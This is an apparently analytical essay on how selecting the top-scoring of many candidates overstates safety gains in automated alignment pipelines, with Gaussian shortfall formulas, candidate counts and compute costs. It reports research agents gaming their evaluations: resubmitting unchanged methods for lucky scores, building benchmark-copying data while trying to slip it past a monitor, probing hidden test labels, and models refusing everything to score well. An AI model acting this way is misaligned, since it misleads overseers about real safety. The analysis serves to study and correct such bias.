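# How far selection on safety scores misleads at realistic volumes of automated alignment research

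## What an automated alignment pipeline selects, and how its score can mislead

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as their builders and users intend, for example by telling the truth or declining to help with serious harm. Automated alignment research gives part of that work to AI agents. An agent proposes a way of training a model, trains the model, measures how safely it behaves on a set of tests, and tries again. A pipeline of such agents can test hundreds of training methods, and it usually keeps the one with the highest safety score.

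Statisticians have known for decades that the highest of many imperfect measurements tends to be too high, an effect called the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. This rule therefore tends to overstate the selected method's performance, by an amount that depends on how many methods the pipeline tries and what kinds of errors its tests make.

### One pipeline, step by step

One well-documented pipeline comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). Its agents worked on ten alignment failures, one at a time. These included deception, sycophancy (caving to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request). For each failure, Chen and colleagues picked a small open model with plenty of room to improve, such as Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion parameters, for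 deception.

A run begins with four "librarian" agents, which write a shared survey of published methods. Five research agents, each running Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.8, then work in parallel. In every iteration, an agent reads the survey and a leaderboard of what all five have tried so far, searches the web, ranks a few ideas and writes a short paper on its top choice before it has any results. A monitoring model reads the agent's code and rejects it if it uses benchmark data or takes training text from the agent or a larger model. The agent then trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and sends it to a separate evaluator. The score and code go on a shared forum, where the other agents can build on the method. The run continues for up to 48 hours, or until scores stop rising. The pipeline then selects the highest-scoring method on the leaderboard.

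A *candidate* is a training method together with the model it produces, and n is the number of candidates the pipeline scores. In these runs, n was roughly 150 for each failure.

The score comes from three to five public benchmarks per failure. On each one the evaluator computes the *headroom closed*, the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method closes:

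headroom closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

On RAGTruth, a test of whether a model's answers stick to a supplied document, the untrained model scored 0.577. A candidate that raised this to 0.79 would close about half the headroom. The evaluator then takes the geometric mean across the benchmarks, which lowers the score when results are uneven. A candidate that closes 60% of the headroom on three benchmarks and 5% on a fourth gets 32%, compared with 46% under an ordinary average. If any benchmark stays at or below its baseline, the whole score is zero. Anthropic's summary of the work calls this score the percentage of the safety gap closed and reports 82% for the winner of a deception run with more than 150 attempts.

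Two further checks supplement the score. A *gate* is a pass-or-fail test that disqualifies a candidate whatever its score. Here it covers general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following, and a candidate fails if its 95% confidence interval on any of the three lies wholly below that of the untrained model. A *held-out benchmark*, which the agents never see, tests whether the improvement carries over to new material. Chen and colleagues also used this benchmark for a second round of selection, picking the method with the best held-out score from the leading methods on the leaderboard. They then tested that method on larger models and under Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model invents adversarial conversations to draw bad behaviour out of another. They acknowledge that the held-out benchmark served as a validation set for that choice, leaving Petri as the only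 test not used for selection.

### The score and the thing it stands for

The *proxy score* is the number used to rank the candidates. The *target* is the safety property that the score ought to track, such as honest behaviour towards real users in situations that no benchmark author thought of. The *selection shortfall* is the selected candidate's expected proxy score minus its expected target value, both in the same units. Suppose the winner's proxy score is 82% of headroom closed, and a perfect measurement of honesty in deployment would give 70%. The gap for that winner is 12 percentage points, and the shortfall is the average of such gaps over many repetitions of the whole search.

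Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluations are only proxies for misbehaviour in deployment, and their wording became more careful between versions. In the blog post, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. In the later paper, "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations" do so, and the title no longer includes "reliably". The later wording is better because fixing a benchmark in advance stops anyone from changing the criterion afterwards but doesn't ensure that the benchmark measures the right thing.

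This problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it, and safety evaluation has an example of each.

- *Regressional*: selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its error, as when a candidate tops the leaderboard partly because the test happened to contain prompts that it handles well.
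- *Extremal*: selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds, as when training damages a model so badly that it produces babble, and an automated judge finds nothing harmful in it.
- *Causal*: someone intervenes on a feature that merely accompanied the goal, as when careful models tend to add warnings to their answers and a training method instils the warnings without the care.
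- *Adversarial*: an agent with aims of its own exploits the measure, as when a model recognises a safety audit and behaves well only while it lasts.

Chen and colleagues added gates against both the babble and the audit-spotting when they ran their agents on models of 32 and 72 billion parameters. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) did not account for adversarial effects because the models in its experiments were too weak to manipulate anything, and it warned that its results might break down once models could. Four years later, Chen and colleagues observed adversarial effects when they confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 agent trajectories. In ten of these, the agent built training data that copied a benchmark's format while trying to get the data past the monitor.

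*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats the four categories as candidate explanations that each need evidence of their own mechanism, so a misleading score alone does not identify its cause. For example, a model that has learned to refuse everything might be a causal case, if training instilled refusal without the good judgement that used to accompany it, or an extremal one, if moderate refusal tracks safety and total refusal does not. A coarser division is more useful for estimating the size of the shortfall.

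### Sampling noise and systematic error

One can write the proxy score of any candidate as a sum:

proxy score = target value + systematic error + sampling noise

*Sampling noise* is the part of the error that changes when the evaluator scores the same candidate again, on new test items or with a new random seed. The benchmarks in the August study have around 200 test examples each on average. For a candidate whose true pass rate is 80%, sampling noise gives the measured rate on 200 pass-or-fail items a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points. If the untrained model passed 60%, the headroom formula divides that standard deviation by 0.4, which makes it 7 points of headroom on that benchmark.

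The agents noticed this. In 26 of the 39 cheating attempts, they resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. One agent correctly reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One of these re-runs, of a method that already worked well, reached the top three of its leaderboard. A pipeline that scores 150 different candidates once each and keeps the highest scorer also selects partly for luck, even if every agent is honest.

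*Systematic error* remains however often the evaluator rescores a candidate, because the metric rewards something other than the target. Refusal is the clearest example. In a side experiment, Chen and colleagues ran teams of agents that each saw scores from a single jailbreak benchmark, behind a gate that rejected models for refusing too many harmless requests. On HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, methods that failed the gate closed 80.1% of the headroom, compared with 28.6% for methods that passed. Among the rejected models, compliance with harmless requests fell as low as 0.06, against a floor of 0.58. Such a model would do just as well on a thousand new harmful requests, since it refuses nearly everything. Its high score is accurate if the target is only that the model never assists harm, but badly wrong if the model should also help with harmless requests.

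Sampling noise and systematic error need to be distinguished because scoring the winner again on new items from the same benchmark corrects only for the noise. The pipeline did not select the winner for its luck on the new items, so the sampling noise in the second score is zero on average, but the systematic error remains in full. The drop from the first score to the second therefore estimates only the part of the shortfall that comes from luck.

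Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much of a score gain comes from luck. They let small language models rewrite their own instructions over many generations, keeping a rewrite whenever it scored better on a fixed set of test questions. By the end, the score on that set exceeded accuracy on separate questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. Scoring the first and current instructions on 64 questions not used for selection removed the average bias from the reported gain, although a single estimate could still be off by about 6 points.

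However, Hu and Tang's target was accuracy on questions of the same type, so the separate questions measured it directly. A safety pipeline lacks this advantage, because more questions about deception from the same benchmark measure performance on that benchmark rather than deception itself.

A held-out benchmark from a different source helps more, since it can expose errors specific to the original tests, though not errors that both share. In the main jailbreak run, the agents developed their methods against HarmBench and another benchmark, and StrongREJECT was the held-out test. But StrongREJECT also rewarded blanket refusal when Chen and colleagues made it the scored benchmark in the side experiment, so moving from one test to the other would not have revealed the problem. Methods that failed the refusal gate closed 95.2% of StrongREJECT's headroom, while those that passed closed 43.1%.

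### Weak pressure, or broken assumptions

Picking the best of 150 candidates is arguably a mild operation, since the agents would have produced the winner anyway. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a bound for answers drawn from a language model. Choosing the best of n answers shifts the distribution of outputs by at most log n − (n − 1)/n in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. At n = 150 the bound is 4.0 in natural-log units, and drawing ten times as many answers adds only another 2.3.

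The errors also look well behaved on this view. For normally distributed errors, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak form of the law, and the shortfall grows roughly as the square root of log n. The regressional effect remains, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as seemingly the easiest of the four Goodhart effects to beat, because anyone who knows how noisy the scores are can use Bayes' rule to discount the winner's score.

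Critics of this argument can accept all of its mathematics and still object that real pipelines do not meet its conditions. In the August study, agents read the leaderboard and built on the top-scoring code, so later candidates were not independent of earlier ones. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods used the same basic technique, so the benchmarks may well misjudge them in the same way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only judge in the Petri audits of the winning methods, so a blind spot in that model would affect all of those audits.

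Errors also need not follow a normal curve. In the simulations in *Whether or Where?* (2026), when extreme errors were common enough, choosing from more candidates eventually made the selected one worse, in one case worse than a random pick. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cautions that the reassuring bound still grows, though only logarithmically, and that a rare exploit is likely to turn up given enough draws. If one candidate in a hundred games the metric by accident, the chance of getting at least one is about 10% in 10 independent tries and 78% in 150.

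Chen and colleagues commit only to the direction of the bias. They compare their agents with human researchers, who could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. They note there that the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and that taking the maximum of noisy evaluations pushes it upwards. They don't estimate the size of the effect there, and they mention only noise as its source. If the optimists are right, one can calculate the correction to a figure like 82% from the number of candidates and the noise in the scores, but if the critics are right, that correction could be small and still miss most of the shortfall.

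## Why Gaussian errors give a shortfall that grows slowly

The optimistic calculation uses three quantities: how much the candidates really differ, how large the errors in their scores are, and how many candidates the pipeline scores. With a few assumptions about the errors, a one-line formula then gives the selection shortfall.

### From one score to the best of n

Suppose the candidates' target values follow a normal distribution (the bell curve, also called Gaussian) with standard deviation s_T. Scoring a candidate adds an error, which is also normal, averages zero and has standard deviation s_E. This error covers sampling noise and systematic error together, and it has nothing to do with how good the candidate is. The variances of independent quantities add, so the standard deviation of the scores, s_S, satisfies

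s_S² = s_T² + s_E²

The pipeline scores n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Let m(n) be the expected value of the largest of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The scores have standard deviation s_S, so the highest score is on average s_S · m(n) above the mean score.

Only part of that lead is real. *How much do you believe your results?* (Neyman, 2023), an essay about an imaginary programme of medical trials, derives the size of that part. If the quantities are normal and a candidate's score is x above average, the best guess is that its target value is βx above average, for some constant β. We can find β by multiplying each candidate's lead in target value by its lead in score and averaging the products over all candidates. The error is independent of the target, so it averages out and leaves s_T². Replacing the lead in target value with the guess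 βx gives β · s_S² for the same average, so β = s_T²/s_S².

This fraction applies to the winner as much as to any other candidate. For someone who already knows the winner's score, the fact that it beat the rest carries no further information about its error, because the other scores depend only on the other candidates. Measured from the average candidate, which is what a random pick would deliver, the results are:

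expected score gain = s_S · m(n)

expected target gain = (s_T² / s_S) · m(n)

selection shortfall = (s_E² / s_S) · m(n)

The number of candidates, n, affects the three lines only through m(n), which multiplies each of them. The illusory share of the gain is therefore s_E²/s_S² for any n. It is 20% if the errors are half as large as the true differences, 50% if they are equally large, and 90% if the errors are three times as large.

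Under these assumptions, the target gain also keeps rising with n, so scoring more candidates gives a better winner on average, even though the gap between the winner's score and its true value widens too. Someone who knows s_T and s_E can work out how much of the reported gain to believe.

### How slowly m(n) grows

High values of a normal distribution become rare very quickly. About one draw in 44 is more than 2 standard deviations above the mean, and about one in 740 is more than 3 above, so raising the expected highest draw from around 2 to around 3 takes roughly 17 times as many draws. Raising it from around 4 to around 5 takes about 110 times as many.

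A short argument turns this into a bound. Let Z₁ to Zₙ be the n draws, and pick any positive number λ. The exponential function curves upwards, so e^(λ·m(n)) is at most the average value of e^(λ·max), where max is the largest draw. And e^(λ·max) is one of the n terms e^(λZ₁), ..., e^(λZₙ), all of them positive, so it can't exceed their sum. Each term averages e^(λ²/2), a standard property of the normal distribution. Together these steps give

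e^(λ·m(n)) ≤ n · e^(λ²/2)

and, after taking logarithms and dividing by λ,

m(n) ≤ (ln n)/λ + λ/2

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2 ln n), where it equals √(2 ln n). This bound holds even if the draws are not independent (Nobel 2023, *Gaussian Extreme Values*, university lecture notes). For independent draws, m(n) gets proportionally closer to the bound as n grows, but the bound is noticeably too high at the sizes that matter here. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, an online reference, lists exact values of m(n) up to n = 200 and compares methods for larger n.

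| Candidates scored (n) | m(n) | Bound √(2 ln n) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 150 | 2.65 | 3.17 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 |
| 10,000,000,000 | 6.45 | 6.79 |

Going from 150 candidates to 1,000 raises m(n), and with it the shortfall, by 22%. Doubling the shortfall takes about ten million candidates, and at ten billion it is 2.4 times its value at 150.

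Choosing among finished candidates also seems to optimise a score less strongly than other methods do. In a post on the mathematics of Goodhart's law, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarisation could typically move a model about 10 natural-log units of Kullback–Leibler divergence from its starting point before true performance began to fall. Reaching that distance by picking the best of n answers would take about 60,000 answers, or 400 times the number of candidates in one of the August runs. However, this comparison understates the optimisation in the pipeline, because OpenAI was counting answers from one fixed model, whereas each candidate in a pipeline is a model that has already been optimised by its own training, which n doesn't measure.

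### An example with 200 test items

Suppose a benchmark has 200 pass-or-fail items, close to the average in the study by Chen and colleagues, and candidates pass about half of them. Sampling noise then has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. Assume for now that there is no systematic error, so s_E is 3.5. For the true spread between candidates, s_T, we use 5 points, which is a guess. The scores then have a standard deviation of 6.1 points, and 33% of any gain from selection is illusory.

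| n | Score gain | Target gain | Shortfall | Shortfall if all candidates are equally good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.4 | 6.3 | 3.1 | 5.4 |
| 150 | 16.2 | 10.9 | 5.3 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 19.8 | 13.3 | 6.5 | 11.3 |
| 10,000 | 23.5 | 15.8 | 7.7 | 13.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 29.7 | 19.9 | 9.8 | 17.0 |

All figures are percentage points of accuracy. If the untrained model passed 40% of the items, the headroom formula would divide these figures by 0.6, so the 5.3 points at n = 150 would become 8.9 points of headroom.

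Extending the search from 150 candidates to 1,000 would add 3.6 points to the winning score, of which 2.4 would be real. That is a small improvement for 850 extra training runs.

The last column sets s_T to zero, so all candidates are equally good and the whole gain is noise. The winner among 150 such methods would still score 9.3 points above the average. The agents that resubmitted an unchanged method in the August study exploited this noise on a small scale. With noise of 3.5 points, the best of five submissions of one model would score, on average, 4.1 points above the model's true level.

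True differences between candidates shrink the shortfall because the pipeline then selects partly on those differences rather than only on error. At n = 150, the shortfall is 9.3 points with no true spread and 5.3 with a true spread of 5 points, so the number of experiments alone does not determine it.

The shortfall depends more on the size of the test than on the number of candidates. With 800 items instead of 200, s_E halves to 1.75 points and the shortfall at n = 150 drops from 5.3 points to 1.5. The best of a million candidates would then have a shortfall of 2.8 points, which is less than that of the best of ten on the 200-item test. Averaging over four benchmarks of 200 items would have a similar effect if their noise were independent. The August pipeline combines three to five benchmarks, so sampling noise probably affects it less than it does in the single-benchmark calculations.

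With 150 candidates and 200 items, the winner's score would exceed its true value by an average of 5.3 points, with a standard deviation of about 3 points across runs. In about 4% of runs, the score would be below the true value.

The formula also applies to the comparison between agents and human researchers. Chen and colleagues compared the best agent method for each failure with the best human idea, so both scores are maxima. But they had only 30 human ideas for seven failures, or about four each, and m(4) is 1.03. With the same spreads as in the example, selection would inflate the best human score by 2.1 points and the best agent score by 5.3, giving the agents a lead of a little over 3 points from selection alone. They also trained each human idea with three random seeds, which should reduce the noise in the human scores and slightly widen this gap.

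### The optimizer's curse and its remedy

Decision analysts have studied the same problem in choices between projects or investments. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, considered someone who chooses among several options by picking the one with the highest estimated value. That option tends to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased (correct on average).

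*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) proves that the winner's estimate is, on average, at least as high as its true value. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, and its true value is at most that of the truly best option. The winner's overestimate is therefore at least as large as the error in the estimate for the truly best option, which averages zero. The proof does not require the errors to be normal or independent of one another.

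Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options, each worth zero, and independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, which is m(3). Equal options are the worst case, as in the last column of the table above. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time and the expected disappointment falls to 0.54.

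The original paper put that last figure at 0.22, but a reader found a mistake in the simulation, and Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction. When the options' true values are two standard deviations apart, the disappointment is 0.21, not the 0.05 first printed. True differences between options therefore weaken the curse, but much more slowly than the original figures suggested.

In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman attributes the problem to the naive estimate of what the choice is worth, and stresses that the curse doesn't mean the optimizer chose badly. Likewise, if every score in the example pipeline is equally noisy, the top scorer is still the best bet, and only its score needs correcting.

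Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat the estimates sceptically. The analyst states in advance what values are plausible, combines this prior expectation with each noisy estimate by Bayes' rule, and ranks the options on the results. In the normal model, this amounts to shrinking every score towards the mean:

estimated target = average score + (s_T² / s_S²) × (score − average score)

In the 200-item example, the multiplier is 0.67. If the average candidate passes 50% of the items and the best of 150 passes 66.2%, the shrunken estimate for the winner is 60.9%, which removes the expected shortfall of 5.3 points.

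This correction doesn't depend on the number of candidates, n, even though the shortfall grows with n. A larger search produces a more extreme winner, and shrinking by a fixed fraction takes more points off a more extreme score. Neyman makes the same point about his medical trials. When true quality and noise have equal spreads, one should expect the true quality to be half as far from the average as the measured result, whether or not anyone picked that result for being the best.

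Shrinkage can also change which candidate wins if some scores are noisier than others. Neyman imagines 2,000 treatments whose true quality has a standard deviation of 1. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 in half of the trials and 3 in the other half. The ten highest raw scores all come from the noisier half. The right multiplier is 0.5 for scores from the less noisy trials and 0.1 for the rest, and after shrinkage the top ten almost certainly all come from the less noisy half. Even if the treatments in the noisier trials were better on average by a full standard deviation, the top treatment after shrinkage would probably still come from the less noisy half.

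This could easily happen in alignment pipelines, because some training methods give similar results every time while others vary widely with the random seed. A leaderboard that records one score per method favours the more variable methods.

The shortfall gets worse if nobody knows how noisy each score is. In Neyman's last example, the noise level varies from trial to trial and the reader sees only the result. A very high result is then mostly evidence of a very noisy trial. Expected quality peaks at 0.57, for a result of about 2.8, and falls for higher results.

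A practical difficulty with Bayesian correction, which Ben-Haim raises, is knowing where to get the probability distributions. A pipeline with 150 scored candidates can get part of this information from its own data. The variance of the leaderboard scores estimates s_S². Rescoring some candidates on fresh items gives an estimate of the sampling noise variance, and subtracting that from s_S² leaves the variance of whatever persists across rescorings. In the example, 37.25 minus 12.25 gives 25, which is the correct s_T². Hierarchical Bayesian models, which Gelman and two co-authors also applied to this kind of problem in 2007, do this estimation and the shrinkage together.

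But systematic error persists too, and the subtraction counts it as real quality. Suppose each candidate also has a normally distributed systematic error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The true shortfall at n = 150 is then 12.5 points. A pipeline that estimates its noise by rescoring would shrink the winner's score by 4.1 points and leave the other 8.4 uncorrected. The formula covers both kinds of error, but only if s_E includes both.

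### What the calculation assumes

The winner's score is too high on average whenever the scores are unbiased, but the excess grows slowly only under stronger assumptions.

Independence is the least important assumption. The winner's error can't exceed the largest error among the n candidates, and Nobel's bound on the largest of n normal draws doesn't require the draws to be independent. So if every candidate's error is normal with mean zero and standard deviation s_E, the shortfall is at most s_E · √(2 ln n), even if candidates share errors or the errors are related to the targets. In the 200-item example, this bound is 11.1 points at n = 150 and 18.4 at n = 1,000,000. The exact formula still requires independence, as does the conclusion that the target keeps rising with n.

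The ceiling depends on the errors having thin tails, meaning that very large errors are extremely rare. A normal error with a standard deviation of 3.5 points exceeds 17.5 points about once in 3.5 million draws. Methods that exploit a loophole in the metric can gain far more than 17.5 points in one step, as blanket refusal did on HarmBench.

The errors must also average zero and have the same spread for every candidate. If the metric overrates all candidates by the same amount, the shortfall is larger by that amount at any n. If some candidates have noisier scores than others, the noisiest group determines the upper limit on the shortfall and is selected disproportionately often.

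Finally, the calculation treats the n candidates as fixed before the pipeline scores any of them, but in the August study an error in an early score could influence which candidates came later.

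## How many experiments automated pipelines run and could run

The Gaussian formula needs a value for n, and one project can yield several very different counts. Chen and colleagues give a total of 1,601 methods, but these came from ten separate searches, each with its own winner and roughly 150 scored candidates.

### What counts towards n

For the selection shortfall, n is the number of scored results that compete for one choice on one metric, which excludes much of what agents produce.

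A proposal adds to n only when the evaluator scores it. In the side experiment on jailbreaks, three teams of eight agents proposed 1,188 methods but trained and scored only 453, or 38%. Each team had its own benchmark and its own winner, so n averaged 151 per team. In another variant, a judge model rejected every proposal it didn't rate as surprising enough, and the agents could resubmit without limit. The judge could screen any number of proposals without adding to n, because it didn't use the safety score.

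Filters of this kind may become more important. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to forecast whether a method will work, so that only the most promising ideas go on to expensive experiments. A pipeline that forecasts results for 10,000 ideas and trains the best 100 has an n of 100 on the safety score, but it has already selected the top 1% on the forecast. If the forecaster was trained on past benchmark scores, it probably shares some of the benchmark's systematic errors, and the pipeline would select for those errors before training anything.

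Random seeds are harder to classify. The seed fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the order of the examples, so the same method with a new seed gives a slightly different model. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes two ways that agents used seeds when searching for methods to train a strong model on a weaker model's labels. One method trained 16 models with different seeds and combined their predictions into a single submission, which makes it one candidate. In an extreme case, each seed was another chance to score well by luck, because an agent tried many seeds, kept the model with the best test score, used it to train the next generation and repeated the cycle.

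Extra seeds don't add new methods, though. If a pipeline tries 150 methods and keeps the best of five seeds for each, it makes 750 draws of sampling noise but only 150 draws of systematic error, so the two need separate values of n.

Agents can also run private trials before they submit anything. If these trials aren't scored on the real metric, luck on that metric can't affect which one an agent picks, but the agent's own test may still share the metric's systematic errors. The best human idea for reducing deception included a similar step, in which the method generates test prompts and uses them to choose among several saved versions of the model. The leaderboard would show one candidate however many versions the method compared.

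Limiting submissions doesn't necessarily limit the search. Wen and colleagues allowed unlimited submissions, and they report that a cap suppressed their agents' exploits only when it was as tight as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of research. Under any practical cap, the agents rationed their submissions and the same exploits appeared.

The value of n also depends on which selection is being analyzed. The August study's second round of selection compared only the three leading methods on the held-out benchmark, so n was 3. The value of m(3) is 0.85, compared with 2.65 for the 150 candidates on the leaderboard. Luck therefore inflates the selected method's held-out score much less than it inflates the top leaderboard score.

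Repeating a search can increase n without anyone noticing. Chen and colleagues ran 21 further team searches on jailbreaks to compare ways of using human ideas. They averaged the results within each condition, so these runs didn't add to the n of any reported winner. If a lab instead kept the best method from all 21 searches, and each search had scored 150 candidates, n would be 3,150.

### Published counts

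The smallest search with a clear count is in *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), which describes an agent that starts from a single example of bad behaviour and tries to fix the underlying failure. For each failure, the agent ran ten rounds of data generation, with five or six hypotheses per round about what triggers the behaviour. It then tried fine-tuning the model 30 times, adjusting settings such as the learning rate and the mix of training data each time. Only the 30 fine-tuning attempts are candidates, since the hypotheses just determine what goes into the training and test data.

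Zhang and colleagues measured how often the model misbehaved and how often it was too defensive with harmless queries. They highlighted every attempt that no other attempt beat on both measures. Because this left no single top score, an n of 30 describes the selection only roughly.

The largest numbers of candidates for a single choice come from the week-long runs in the August study, in which twelve agents worked on a 32-billion-parameter model and another twelve on a 72-billion-parameter model. The evaluator scored 340 candidates for the smaller model and 227 for the larger one. Each score combined ten safety dimensions from an audit of 548 conversations, so all the candidates for a model were compared on one number. Chen and colleagues used an audit partly because covering ten failures with separate benchmarks would have required 30 to 50 evaluations per candidate.

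Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model than the others. Sonnet 5 tested over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. To keep each attempt quick, they allowed it to change only the training data, not the training method.

| Search | Candidates scored | Passed all gates | m(n) for candidates scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3, per failure | 30 | – | 2.04 |
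| Early Opus 4.8 checkpoint | over 50 | – | 2.25 |
| Small models, average per failure | about 150 | – | 2.65 |
| Single-benchmark jailbreak runs, average per team | 151 | 135 | 2.65 |
| 72-billion-parameter model | 227 | 137 | 2.79 |
| 32-billion-parameter model | 340 | 267 | 2.92 |

A candidate that fails a gate can't win, so one could argue for using the number that passed. This makes little difference to m(n). For the 72-billion-parameter model, where 40% of candidates failed, it would fall from 2.79 to 2.62. (The gates also remove some of the highest scorers, which affects the winner's score far more than the smaller count does.)

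The number of methods averaged 150 per failure but varied between failures. When Chen and colleagues compared training-set sizes with scores, they had usable sizes for 119 methods on power seeking but only 34 on reward hacking. They recovered sizes for at least 77% of the methods on every failure, so the reward-hacking search was probably much smaller than average. With 34 candidates, m(n) would be 2.1, about a fifth lower than with 150.

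Wen and colleagues report hours and cost but not the total number of submissions. Nine agents worked for five days, using 800 agent-hours in total and costing about $18,000. Each fine-tuning run took less than two hours. If every agent had trained one model at a time without a break, at two hours per model, they would have trained 400 models in total. The true number could be higher, because many runs were probably shorter, or lower, because the agents also spent time reading and analysing results.

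Even an exact count of submissions would overstate the number of methods tested. Some agents made submissions only to work out hidden test labels, changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose.

Human researchers usually try very few methods. Two researchers on the weak-to-strong project, for example, spent seven days tuning four existing methods as a baseline. Automation has therefore already raised n from single digits to the hundreds.

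### What a candidate costs

Published figures show roughly how much computing each candidate takes at three model sizes. In the August study's main runs, training took half an hour on one H200, an Nvidia data-centre graphics processor (GPU). Each safety benchmark could take up to another 30 minutes, and the agents also needed time to read, plan and write code.

We can avoid estimating these parts separately by counting all the time that a run took. Five agents working for up to 48 hours use at most 240 agent-hours, or 1.6 agent-hours for each of the 150 candidates. If every agent occupied one GPU throughout, that is also 1.6 GPU-hours per candidate.

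The week-long runs used far more hardware. Each of the twelve agents had eight H100s, slightly older Nvidia GPUs, for seven days:

12 agents × 8 GPUs × 168 hours = 16,128 GPU-hours

This comes to 47 GPU-hours per scored candidate for the 32-billion-parameter model and 71 for the 72-billion-parameter model. These figures include any time the GPUs stood idle, so comparing them with the half-hour of training in the small-model runs would be misleading. Compared with 1.6 GPU-hours, a candidate took about 30 times as much GPU time for the 32-billion-parameter model and 44 times as much for the 72-billion-parameter model.

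Chen and colleagues estimated that each agent cost only about $4 per hour to run. GPU prices depend on the supplier and the length of the contract, so the estimates below assume $3 per GPU-hour for illustration. They exclude any separate charge for the models that conduct and judge the audits.

| Candidates | Small models | 32 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $11 | $166 | $249 |
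| 1,000 | $11,000 | $170,000 | $250,000 |
| 100,000 | $1.1 million | $17 million | $25 million |
| 1,000,000 | $11 million | $170 million | $250 million |

Doubling the GPU price would raise the small-model costs by 43% and the others by 86%. Wen and colleagues paid about $22 per agent-hour for computing and model access together, whereas the assumptions behind the small-model column give $7. At their rate, a small-model candidate would cost $35, and a million would cost $35 million.

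These estimates suggest that money does not limit small-model searches to 150 candidates. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 per hour for up to eight hours per idea, so the 30 human ideas cost at most $36,000. The same amount would pay for about 3,200 small-model candidates.

Larger models require much more compute. A million candidates at the 72-billion-parameter scale would take 71 million GPU-hours, or about 8,100 GPUs running for a year. There are no comparable compute figures for frontier models, but the Opus 4.8 run gives a rough idea of the time needed. At its rate of 50 candidates in 60 hours, a single search would take 50 days to reach 1,000 candidates and 137 years to reach a million, so a search of that size would have to run many copies of a frontier model in parallel.

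Tests may also become slower. Chen and colleagues expect that some harder failures will appear only when a model works on a task for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably. An evaluation that takes days limits n much more than a 30-minute benchmark does, so a pipeline could end up testing the most important candidates least often.

### Why 30,000 agents don't make 30,000 experiments

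According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. At 1.6 agent-hours per candidate, that many agents could score nearly 19,000 small-model candidates an hour, or a million in a little over two days.

Most of the 30,000 agents were probably not working on safety. Mint also reports that in a sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part that AI drove. If agents divided their time in the same way as that AI-driven part, about 3,600 of them would be working on safety.

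This is a rough guess, since safety's share of agents may differ from its share of computing power. Raj's *AI is now building AI* relays Anthropic's caution that computing power is an imperfect measure of a lab's focus on safety, because safety research can take a lot of time without needing as much computing power as training a frontier model. The share of agents working on safety could therefore be higher than 12%.

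The reports also leave unclear how much of the safety work was testing training methods. Mint and Raj say the 6% and 12% went to safety work in general, whereas Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, says they went to safety monitoring. If most of the work was monitoring, few agents may have been running experiments like those in the August study.

Agents also need GPUs to train models. At eight GPUs per agent, as in the week-long runs, 3,600 agents would occupy 28,800 GPUs, and all 30,000 would occupy 240,000. Adding agents without adding GPUs would produce more proposals but not more trained models.

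Finally, n grows with the number of agents only if they work on the same problem. If the 3,600 agents were split evenly across 100 safety problems and ran small-model experiments all day, each problem would get 36 agents and about 540 scored candidates a day. That is still more than three times the n of a main run in the August study. Dividing up the work would therefore slow the growth of n, but n would still become large.

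### Three scenarios for n

Three values of n cover the range from current practice to a plausible upper limit.

| Scenario | n | m(n) | Gaussian shortfall relative to the low scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 150 | 2.65 | 1.00 |
| Middle | 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.45 |
| High | 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 1.84 |

The low scenario matches the search the August study ran for a typical failure. It is also the best guide for now to searches on frontier models, although 50 candidates would be closer to the one published example and would reduce the shortfall by 15%. Pipelines may stay near the low scenario if longer searches bring little improvement. On the 72-billion-parameter model, the agents searched for the full week, but none of their last 112 submissions beat the best earlier one.

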